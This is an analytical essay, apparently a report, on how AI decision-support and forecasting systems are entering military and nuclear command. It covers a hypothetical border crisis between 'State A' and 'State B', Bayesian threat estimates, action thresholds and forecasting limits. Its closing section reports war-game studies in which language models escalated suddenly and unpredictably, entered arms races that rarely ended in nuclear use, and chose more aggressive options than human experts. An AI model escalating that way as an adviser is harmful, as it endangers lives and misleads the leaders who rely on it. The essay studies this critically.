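Some commanders would like to go further. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has heard them ask for a system that would use the results of war games to give them the solution in a real crisis. The technology news site Futurism quotes her remarks, which she meant as a warning. Such a system would serve a purely prescriptive function, but so far commanders have only asked for it.

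Forecasting software is already on sale. Rhombus Power, an American company, has a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform for strategic decisions. Performance figures are rare, but The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the company's product Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure means little unless we know what the predictions were about, because a system could reach it by predicting thousands of routine events correctly and missing every important one.

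### Early warning and nuclear command

By the 1970s, American early-warning satellites could automatically pick out the heat of a missile launch from its background, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists. Software that learns from examples is newer. Early-warning sensors, part of a command network with more than 200 components, already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

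Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Operators can compare its answer to this puzzle with readings from other sensors. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit announced more ambitious plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that human analysts might miss. Some of those connections will be harder to check, especially if they concern what a rival is preparing to do.

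Strategic Command's leaders have described uses of AI closer to the president. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays records that Cotton also saw opportunities to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems. According to the defence website Warrior Maven, Cotton suggested on another occasion that faster data processing could help give the president options in minutes instead of hours. He ruled out anything like the computer that takes control of the nuclear arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

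Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke in similar terms at a conference in August 2026. He said AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and that decision-support and wargaming tools can quickly model missions for leaders. The first use is predictive, and the second helps leaders choose an option. But he also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Programmes often fail to mature, and agencies keep their data to themselves.

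In a joint interview with Correll, the head of US Transportation Command said AI helps his command generate options for moving forces and predict how weather and sea conditions will affect routes. For nuclear capabilities, Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about technology and to keep a human in the loop, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026).

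Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also think that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one exception.

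This is only partly reassuring. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. Without such guidance, AI could become part of nuclear advice through a series of small purchases that nobody regards as a decision about nuclear policy. The Pentagon also gives priority to intelligence analysis and conventional planning, the uses of AI that matter most in State A's crisis.

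### India and Pakistan

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the clearest case of a nuclear-armed state saying officially that it used AI against another. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict, described AI's role to reporters in October 2025. The army combined 23 software applications to form a picture of the battlefield and assess the results of strikes, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*. Operation Sindoor is India's name for the campaign. The commander saw feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on a single screen, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*.

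One application combined live information with 26 years of army data on Pakistani military movements to estimate where a particular gun or missile unit would be. Sahni said it was 94 per cent accurate. In ThePrint's account he did not define accuracy, so it is unclear whether a correct prediction placed a gun within ten metres or only in the right valley. The application did not predict what Pakistan's leaders intended, and Sahni did not describe any software that recommended how far India should escalate.

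But the location of a missile unit can affect escalation. An article in South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, points out that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look alike on sensors. A targeting error against a conventional unit could therefore look to the other side like an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Sahni said that humans had remained in the loop, but an officer who approves a strike based on a location estimate may have no independent way of telling which kind of missile is there.

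According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), Sahni expected a military language model to be ready within about six months and said that the Indian army meant to extend these systems to all the country's borders. That would include the border with China, a third nuclear power. It is unclear whether the language model has since entered service.

Pakistan does not appear to have published a comparable account of AI in its own intelligence or planning during the conflict. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, which shows an interest in the technology but not what AI, if any, Pakistani commanders used in May 2025.

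### China, Russia, Britain and France

The most direct report of a government using software to help with foreign policy dates from 2018, when the South China Morning Post said that China's Foreign Ministry was already using an early system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The article, *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour, is helping to make China's foreign policy*, described software that draws on large amounts of data to assess diplomatic strategies. A foreign ministry is closer to a national leader than a targeting cell is, but there is no public evidence that the software's forecasts reached China's top leaders or played a part in a military crisis. The software's present status is unknown.

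Chinese military research goes further than anything the government says it has in service. In 2024 the same newspaper described an "AI commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University that plays the supreme commander in computer war games. The researchers have confined it to the laboratory. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would need 48 hours. As with DASH-2, the speed doesn't show whether the assessments are any good.

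Much less is known about Russia. It probably still maintains the Perimeter retaliation system, though according to Futurism the system may not be active. In 2014 Russia opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which collects military information for the country's leaders. The centre would be an obvious place to use decision-support software, but there is little reliable public evidence about any use of machine learning there.

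Britain and France have access to a version of Maven through NATO, which finalised its purchase in March 2025 for the command that runs its military operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting, and identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. That sum is for possible work and does not show that a system exists. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), which the Foreign Office paid for, examines how new command systems outside the nuclear forces could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

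France is also buying from a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to models from Mistral AI. Neither country has publicly described an algorithm that advises its prime minister or president on nuclear use.

### How close the software comes to a leader

The table sorts the main systems by SIPRI's three functions and by the most senior user that public evidence supports.

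| System | Function | Most senior known user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (United States) | Descriptive and prescriptive; predictive with language models | Joint Staff and combatant commands | In service |
| Early-warning sensor software (United States) | Descriptive | Warning operators | Simple forms in service |
| DASH-2 and COA-GPT (United States) | Prescriptive | Military planners | Experiments |
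| Thunderforge (United States) | Predictive and prescriptive | Staffs of regional commands | Contract |
| Faster options for the president (United States) | Prescriptive | The president, through Strategic Command | Stated ambition |
| Army battlefield applications (India) | Descriptive and predictive | Army commanders | In service in May 2025 |
| Foreign policy software (China) | Predictive | Foreign Ministry officials | Reported use in 2018 |
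| "AI commander" (China) | Prescriptive | Researchers | Experiment |
| NATO's version of Maven (Britain, France and allies) | Descriptive and prescriptive | NATO commanders | Purchased in 2025 |

Only one row in the table mentions a national leader, and it describes a goal rather than a system in use. No public evidence shows that an algorithm has advised the leader of a nuclear-armed state on whether to escalate in a nuclear crisis.

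Algorithms may nonetheless have influenced such advice without anyone recording it. Shanahan's warning about indirect influence extends to Maven's image recognition and to language models that help with mission analysis. The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media, so algorithms could influence advice to the president without a programme designed for that purpose.

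Rhombus Power says it has already provided something close to algorithmic crisis advice. Company officials told Politico that Rhombus had calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that someone could have mistaken for nuclear escalation, The New Republic recounts. If this is true, the software prevented the kind of error that State A's system may be making. But Rhombus sells the software, and the published account does not identify the government that received the assessment, show that any leader acted on it, or explain how Rhombus knew that the activity was harmless.

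## How a model estimates a threat and when its estimate justifies action

Before recommending missile strikes, State A's system estimates the probability that State B has begun a planned offensive. It then compares that estimate with an action threshold, the probability of attack above which acting has a lower expected loss than waiting. A learned model may combine these steps in a way that nobody can separate, but anyone can do both by hand with a few numbers. The figures for A and B are illustrative.

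### From a flag to a probability

Suppose B's soldiers have crossed the border 1,000 times and 10 of those incursions opened a planned offensive. The base rate, meaning how often an event occurs among all comparable situations, is 1 in 100. Suppose also that A's model flags 90 per cent of the offensives and 10 per cent of the harmless incursions. It would flag 9 of the 10 offensives and 99 of the 990 harmless incursions. Only 9 of the 108 flags would be correct, so the chance that a flagged incursion is the start of an offensive is 8.3 per cent.

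A's leader needs to know how likely an offensive is once the model has flagged one. Harmless incursions are 99 times as common as offensives, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. People often expect the probability to be near 90 per cent because the model catches 90 per cent of offensives, but that figure is the chance of a flag if there is an offensive.

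Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation. The vertical bar means "given":

P(offensive | flag) = P(flag | offensive) × P(offensive) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag), the chance of a flag from any cause, is 0.9 × 0.01 for the real cases plus 0.1 × 0.99 for the harmless ones, or 0.108. The numerator is the first of these terms, 0.009. Dividing 0.009 by 0.108 gives about 0.083, the probability that a flagged case is real.

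The flag raises the chance of an offensive from 1 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Without a flag, the chance would have dropped to about 0.1 per cent. The threat estimate on this night is high by the standard of ordinary border incidents, but the odds are still 11 to 1 that B has planned no offensive.

A's model classifies 900 of the 1,000 incursions correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 990 of them but would miss every offensive. A government buying such software therefore learns very little from a single accuracy figure.

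The estimate also depends heavily on the base rate, which somebody has to choose. One analyst might compare the incursion with every crossing on record and find that 1 in 100 opened an offensive. Another might count only crossings by more than 100 soldiers during a political dispute and get 1 in 20. With a base rate of 1 in 20, the same flag would mean a 32 per cent chance of an offensive. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would mean 0.9 per cent. The narrower comparison seems more relevant, but it leaves fewer past cases, which makes the base rate less certain.

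In a learned model, this choice can be hidden. Because attacks are rare, engineers often train a model on a balanced set of examples, about half of them attacks, so that it has enough attacks to learn from. Unless the engineers correct for this afterwards, the model's outputs will be right only if half of all incursions are attacks. The screen would then show a 90 per cent probability of attack when the true probability is 8.3 per cent.

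After the first flag, the odds of an offensive are 1 to 11. A flag is nine times as likely in a real offensive as in a harmless incursion, so a second, independent flag of the same quality would multiply the odds by nine, to 9 to 11, or a probability of 45 per cent. A third such flag would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

"Independent" here means that a false alarm from one system does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. A program that examines satellite images of trucks and one that examines intercepted orders might be nearly independent. If the second system only repeats the first one's evidence, the estimate should stay at 8.3 per cent. Many pairs would fall in between, because they share a satellite feed or were trained on the same past cases.

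An official who mistakes a repeated warning for independent evidence will therefore believe the danger is more than five times as great as the evidence warrants. KGB analysts ran this risk when secrecy rules hid the sources of the reports they received. The risk may be harder to remove with opaque algorithms, because people comparing two systems may be unable to find out which inputs produced either warning.

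### Why nobody can test the model on a nuclear war

Engineers normally test a model on cases left out of its training data, and A's figures of 90 and 10 per cent would come from such a test. No test cases exist for the outcome that A's leader fears most, because no two states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. Nuclear crises have occurred, but there are few of them to test on.

A peaceful record provides some evidence, and a standard calculation shows how much. If each crisis has the same probability p of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through n independent crises without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. If historians counted 20 such crises, the bound would be about 15 per cent, so 20 peaceful endings are compatible with anything from a negligible risk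 to about a one-in-seven risk in each crisis. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 crises without a nuclear war.

Even this calculation is generous, because real crises are not independent. Several involve the same governments, sometimes with the same leaders, and what happens in one crisis affects how people behave in the next.

A's developers could test the model on something more common, such as whether past incursions grew into conventional offensives, but they would still have few offensives to test it on. If the record contains five and the model flagged all five, it could still miss up to 45 per cent of offensives by the same 95 per cent standard. Data on thousands of harmless incursions would help the developers measure how often the model raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a real attack.

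Acting on a model's warning also makes it harder to judge whether the warning was correct. Suppose that A strikes B's bases after a false alarm and B responds by invading. Because a war followed the warning, a careless analyst may enter the case in the database as a correct warning. If B does not respond, officials in A can say that the strikes prevented an offensive. In either case, the developers cannot tell from the outcome what B had planned before the strikes, yet they may train the next version of the model on the case.

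Even if the tests were excellent, a model's error rates hold only for cases that resemble those in the tests. Statisticians call a change in the cases between training and use "distribution shift". Perhaps most of the harmless incursions in A's data date from years when B kept its trucks far from the border. Since then B has moved its autumn exercises nearby, so many harmless incursions now happen with trucks on the road behind them. If this raises the rate of false alarms from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of an offensive after a flag falls from 8.3 to 2.9 per cent, but the model's output looks the same. An analyst who could see that the trucks had raised the estimate might think of the exercises, but an opaque model doesn't show which inputs raised it.

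A nuclear crisis is an especially large shift from the conditions in a model's training data. Leaders who would send a brigade over the border in an ordinary year may hold back, or rush, when both sides have begun moving nuclear launchers. Data on skirmishes from quieter times contain little information about which they will do.

### Forecasts of wars

Some researchers publish their forecasts of armed conflict and the errors in them, which gives an idea of what is possible with good data. One of the best-known projects, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), predicts how many people will die each month in conflicts involving governments. It covers countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

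Most of these forecasts are for places with no conflict deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87 per cent of the monthly figures for countries are zero, as are 99 per cent of those for the small squares. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

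The no-change rule does well because conflict is "sticky", as *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) puts it. Violence stays at about the same level for long periods and then shifts suddenly. A model trained to minimize its average error will learn to predict no change. That prediction will be right almost every month but wrong in the month when a war starts, which is the month A's leader cares about.

An average can hide the danger, so Hegre and colleagues asked teams in the 2023/24 challenge for a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An expected 1.2 deaths a month could describe a district where one or two people die almost every month, or a district with a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120. A government would prepare very differently for the two. A's system would likewise be more useful if it reported a large chance of a skirmish and a small chance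 of an invasion than if it gave only one label.

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol 2026) describes ShapeFinder, a model that searches the historical record for violence with a similar pattern in space and time, then bases its forecast on what happened next. It outperformed the VIEWS ensemble. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, 7 squares had more than seven deaths each. VIEWS predicted 19 such squares and ShapeFinder predicted 8, though this is only one border, chosen as an illustration. A more accurate model is not always more opaque, since a ShapeFinder user can look up the past cases behind a forecast and decide whether they are good comparisons.

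Knowing what kind of conflict has begun may not help predict how large it will become. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) sorts events from a database of about a million into major unrest, local conflicts, and sporadic or spillover events. These categories did not help predict a conflict's size. If the same is true of conflicts between states, A's system could correctly classify the incursion as a local clash and still be unable to predict whether it will grow.

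Language models have also had difficulty with this task. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both now old, whether deaths in a given country would rise more than 30 per cent above the recent level within 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language press coverage relative to their violence. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage by that measure, and so missed the five escalations that occurred. The models seem to have relied on a fixed assumption about each country.

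A simple statistical model given eleven facts about recent violence, but not the country's identity, did better overall than the language models. The comparison was not quite fair, because the language models at first received only the country's name and the dates. But their overall scores fell when Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompts. Even the simple model was hardly reliable, since between 67 and 77 per cent of its warnings were false, depending on the group of countries.

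### Bots against professional forecasters

Newer language models are far better at forecasting. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest is open to people and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the cup, also directly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The scale is logarithmic. If the bots gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that then happened, a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave it about 61 per cent,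 and a 0.26-point lead means that they gave it 50.1 per cent.

The choice of bots matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Metaculus can tell its good bots from its bad ones because it learns the answers to its questions within months. A government choosing a model to advise it in nuclear crises has no comparable record of the models' accuracy.

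The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar but more disputed result from another contest, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with human scores that stay the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It applies less to the Metaculus results, because people and bots there answered the same questions in the same season.

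On ordinary questions about public events, the best models now forecast roughly as well as the best people. Much of what a government does can be predicted from its past behaviour, its budget and the news, and a model that reads all of these quickly could give A's leader a better starting estimate than a tired adviser could.

It is much less clear that the skill extends to what B's leaders have secretly decided. A Metaculus question must have an answer that people can look up. One question in the spring 2026 round was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, and the answer was public that day. Leaders' intentions seldom become public in this way. If B's troops go home after two days, A will not learn whether B cancelled a planned offensive or never planned one. Historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983. Without answers, nobody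 can score the forecasts or find out which forecaster to trust.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested several language models on the war in Iran by giving them the news as it stood on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked. The models' answers all described the risk of strikes as serious, but they differed on what the American build-up meant. Those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash cited reports of progress in the Geneva talks and described the forces mainly as a way to gain leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was that a deployment so large had created its own pressure to attack.

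Events favoured Claude's reading, but one war is too little evidence to tell skill from luck. The disagreement between the models is more informative, because they all had the same articles and the articles fitted both readings. A government that is bluffing may move the same ships as one that is about to attack. Li and colleagues studied 11 moments in the conflict and found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political signals. In a real crisis, the rival may also be trying to mislead the model.

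A's leader also wants to know what B will do if A strikes the bases, a type of question that ordinary forecasting contests don't include. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a conditional forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the essay appeared, the systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the essay thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

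Even a correct forecast of war after a strike can mislead, because it doesn't show whether the strike would cause the war. Past strikes on an enemy's bases may often have been followed by a major war, but leaders tend to order such strikes when they already have good reason to expect one. The pattern would then reveal little about what the strikes caused. A needs to compare two futures that differ only in whether it strikes, but it can observe only one of them. The institute's researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change a single decision and compare the results. This is a clever way to measure whether a machine can reason about causes at all, but success in the game would not show whether the machine can predict how B's leaders would act.

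The essay also describes how good forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. They used the method that usually works best, which is to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for the present case. One of the essay's examples is a forecast that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, within the year. A single forecast of this kind proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that base rates work badly when the world is changing in ways it has not changed before. They may work badly in a nuclear crisis for the same reason.

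### The action threshold

Even if A's leader accepts the estimate of 8.3 per cent, the decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Most people would go out without an umbrella if the chance of rain were 8.3 per cent, but would refuse to board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

The decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let F be the added loss from acting rather than waiting when the alarm is false, including the people killed by the strikes and the harm from any retaliation by B. Let M be the added loss from waiting rather than acting when the attack is real. M is only the part of the loss from B's offensive that the strikes would have prevented.

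If p is the probability that the attack is real, acting has an expected added loss of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only when the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected added loss of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If wrongly waiting and wrongly striking would bring equal losses, the threshold is 50 per cent, and A should strike only if an offensive is more likely than not. If A judges wrongly waiting to be twenty times worse, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The estimate of 8.3 per cent is above that, so under the formula A should strike even though the odds are 11 to 1 against an offensive.

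| How much worse waiting is than a mistaken strike (M ÷ F) | Action threshold | Advice at an estimate of 8.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Wait |
| 5 times | 16.7% | Wait |
| 11 times | 8.3% | Either |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Strike |
| 100 times | 1% | Strike |

The evidence is the same in every row, but an adviser who thinks waiting is ten times worse than a mistaken strike will tell the leader to wait, while one who thinks it is twelve times worse will recommend launching missiles. They disagree about how to value soldiers' lives, territory and the risk of a wider war, which satellite images cannot resolve.

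Someone has to build this judgement into a system that recommends actions, and may do so without much thought. During training, for example, engineers can set the program to weight a missed offensive twenty times as heavily as a false alarm. The model will then tend to label an incursion "planned offensive" whenever the estimated probability of an offensive exceeds about 5 per cent. A's leader sees the label and naturally takes it to mean an offensive is likely. VRYAN's critical line at 40 had a similar weakness, since no public source explains what losses, if any, its designers weighed when they set it.

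The risk of nuclear war can greatly raise the threshold. Suppose that A's planners first ignore this risk and put F at 5 units of loss and M at 100, which gives the ratio of twenty. They then take into account that the strikes have a 1 in 200 chance of leading to nuclear war, whether or not B had planned an offensive, and that such a war would cost 10,000 units. This adds 50 units to the expected cost of striking, so F rises to 55. M falls to 50 because striking now has a smaller advantage even when the attack is real. The threshold rises from 4.8 to 52 per cent.

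If the chance of nuclear war were 1 in 100 instead, the strikes would have no advantage even against a real offensive, so no estimate of the threat, however high, would justify them. Nobody can measure the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 600 comparable crises without a nuclear war to rule out a risk above 1 in 200.

Waiting also carries a nuclear risk. If B's offensive succeeded, A might face defeat and be tempted to use its own nuclear weapons. Including this risk would raise M and lower the threshold again. A recommendation to strike therefore depends on several guesses about nuclear escalation, and A's leader needs to know what they are.

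### The value of another look

In practice, A can often wait half an hour, send a drone over the trucks and then decide whether to strike. The threshold formula compares only striking now with not striking at all, and including the option to wait can reverse the advice.

If 1,200 flagged incursions each have the 8.3 per cent chance of being real, we would expect about 100 offensives and 1,100 harmless cases. Under the earlier simple losses of 5 for a mistaken strike and 100 for failing to stop an offensive, striking every time would mean 1,100 mistaken strikes and a total loss of 5,500 units.

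Suppose that A first consults an independent source of the same quality as the model. This source flags 90 of the 100 offensives and 110 of the 1,100 harmless cases, and A strikes only in the cases it flags. A makes 110 mistaken strikes, a loss of 550 units, and fails to stop 10 offensives, a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 1,550 units, compared with 5,500 if A struck in all 1,200 cases, and A avoids 990 mistaken attacks on a nuclear-armed neighbour.

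The delay may also make a strike against a real offensive less effective. In this example, looking first is still better unless the delay loses more than about 44 per cent of what an immediate strike would have saved. So even a leader who considers waiting twenty times worse than a mistaken strike should usually send the drone. The exception is an attack that moves so fast that the strikes would be almost useless half an hour later.

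A's software should therefore compare more than "strike" and "do nothing", because a system limited to those two will recommend strikes that a system with a third option would postpone. Precautions that do less harm if the alarm is false also have lower thresholds. Moving the soldiers at the outpost into shelters would do very little harm, so 8.3 per cent is ample reason to do it. Telephoning B's government may be even more valuable if the two armies have a working hotline, although B's answer is not an independent sensor reading and A would have to judge how far to believe it.

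A second look is useful only if it could change the decision. If A's leader would order the strikes whatever the drone found, the half hour is wasted. If the model that raised the alarm also analyzes the drone's video, it may repeat the same mistake.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the data available, and judgement as deciding what outcomes are worth. For A, the images and intercepts are data, 8.3 per cent is a prediction, F and M are judgements, and the strike is the action.

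Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more valuable, because people must decide what to do about each new prediction. In some jobs they can decide in advance. For instance, if a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, a medical program can recommend that treatment along with the diagnosis. When the right response depends on the details of the case, a person has to judge each time.

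In "Prediction and Judgment", Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in military logistics. People have the advantage where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. Automation is dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may pursue the goal efficiently on the basis of a wrong prediction. Intelligence and planning often involve plenty of data but difficult judgements, so people and machines have to work together.

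There are very few data on how nuclear-armed rivals behave at the edge of war, which is the question that matters in State A's crisis, and the judgement is about as hard as any a leader can face. By that reasoning, the crisis is a problem of strategy and command, although it can look like an intelligence problem because the system takes in an enormous amount of data about trucks and radio traffic.

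Goldfarb and Lindsay warn in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that war may lack the good data and clear judgement that machine prediction needs. They conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important. In their 2020 essay, they also question the common claim that replacing people with AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely. They expect a clever opponent to change the problem the machine has learned to solve, making wars longer and less decisive.

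This is a good argument about long wars, but it is less reassuring about a crisis that lasts one night. People may fail to exercise judgement at the right moment even when it is important. If an engineer set the twenty-to-one ratio in peacetime, a person made the judgement, but without knowing about this incursion, these trucks or the launchers at the base. A's leader may then approve the strikes believing that the computer has only reported a fact.

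Estimating the threat and deciding when to act are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The loss from a mistaken strike depends on B's likely response, which must also be predicted. The seemingly technical choice of which past incursions to count as comparable can move the estimate from 8.3 to 32 per cent. Still, a system that displayed the probability, the base rate and the assumed losses separately would let A's leader disagree with one of them without rejecting the rest.

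### An algorithm that argues for restraint

A system similar to one that raises alarms could also expose false ones. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert is mistaken and present the case for restraint.

Sankaran starts from two kinds of stress on the people who handle nuclear warnings. One comes from having too much information and too little time, since a missile may arrive in as little as eight minutes. The American system already reduces this stress by automating much of the analysis. Satellites detect a launch within seconds, radars track the missile separately once it rises above the horizon, and the military command compares both sets of data with current intelligence before the warning goes up the chain. Because this process is already so fast, Sankaran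 expects AI to improve it only slightly.

The other kind of stress is the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which speed does not relieve. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". An algorithm that searched for innocent explanations would give that person an argument against the claim. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alerts and warning-system failures.

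The threshold formula strengthens the proposal. In a decision about nuclear launch, F is the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and M is what the state would lose by waiting to see whether the warheads land. If enough of its submarines would survive to retaliate anyway, M is much smaller than F and the threshold for launching is close to 100 per cent. The algorithm would then only have to establish a reasonable doubt about the alert, not prove it false. For a state that might lose all its weapons on the ground, M is larger and the threshold is lower, so the same doubt is less likely to rule out a launch.

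The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983 is the natural test case, and Sankaran uses it as a leading example. Petrov later recalled that the satellites had reported the launches with the "highest degree of certainty". But the small number of missiles, the newness of the system and the ground radars' failure to detect anything after several minutes suggested a false alarm.

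Bayes' rule shows how much the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real first strikes would have begun with about five missiles, while half of all computer faults would have produced a false report of about that many. A fault would then be 50 times as likely as an attack to produce such a report. Someone who gave the alarm an even chance of being real before learning the number should have lowered that estimate to about 2 per cent. An algorithm could do this calculation instantly, but only if someone had included it.

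Training on past false alerts would probably have helped much less. The alarm came from a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits, and the short record of a new system is unlikely to have contained a similar failure. An algorithm that compared the alert with known malfunctions would therefore probably have faced distribution shift too, even though it was meant to protect against it. It might have found no match, and an anxious officer could have taken that as confirmation of an attack.

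The radar was a better check because it did not depend on the satellites, and sunlight could not cause the same error in it. It could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first but grew stronger with every minute. Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by comparing the satellites' readings with those of another satellite in a different orbit. Both checks added independent evidence without machine learning or an explanation that only an expert could follow.

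Petrov's reasoning also had a weak point, because it assumed that any American first strike would be massive, as Soviet training had taught. If American planners had opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. An algorithm built on that reasoning would make the same assumption, and a rival who discovered this could exploit it.

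Petrov also said that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this was a judgement about F, made in addition to his prediction that the alarm was false. Sankaran hopes that an algorithm can support that kind of prudence. It could do so by lowering the estimated probability of an attack, but someone would still have to decide how much a mistaken war matters.

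Sankaran's other example, Leonard Perroots's advice during the Able Archer exercise, fits the argument less well, because no warning system had reported an incoming attack. An algorithm that suggested the Soviets had gone on alert out of fear would have been useful, but it would have had to produce that explanation when most American analysts did not believe it.

The same approach could help State A on the night of the incursion. A second program could search for harmless reasons for trucks to be on the road and find that B's brigades exchange places at the end of every September. An officer can check that explanation, unlike a bare label, against a calendar and last year's photographs. If it is wrong, A may lose time in responding to a real offensive, so the program needs testing as much as the one that raises the alarm. But A would do much less harm by sending a drone after a mistaken reassurance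 than by firing missiles after a mistaken warning.

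## How language models behave as crisis advisers

State A's system gives its leader a label, whereas a language model can produce a page of advice in ordinary words, describing what B probably intends, listing some possible responses and making a recommendation. No government has published such advice from a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test language models in invented ones. In these experiments, a model "chooses" an option when its output names that option. The reasons it prints may not be the real reasons for that output.

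### Early war games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations in a simulated conflict. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues tested language models and 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The models are long out of date, but the comparison with people is still valuable because the larger studies of 2026 did not include one.

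### Twenty-one simulated crises

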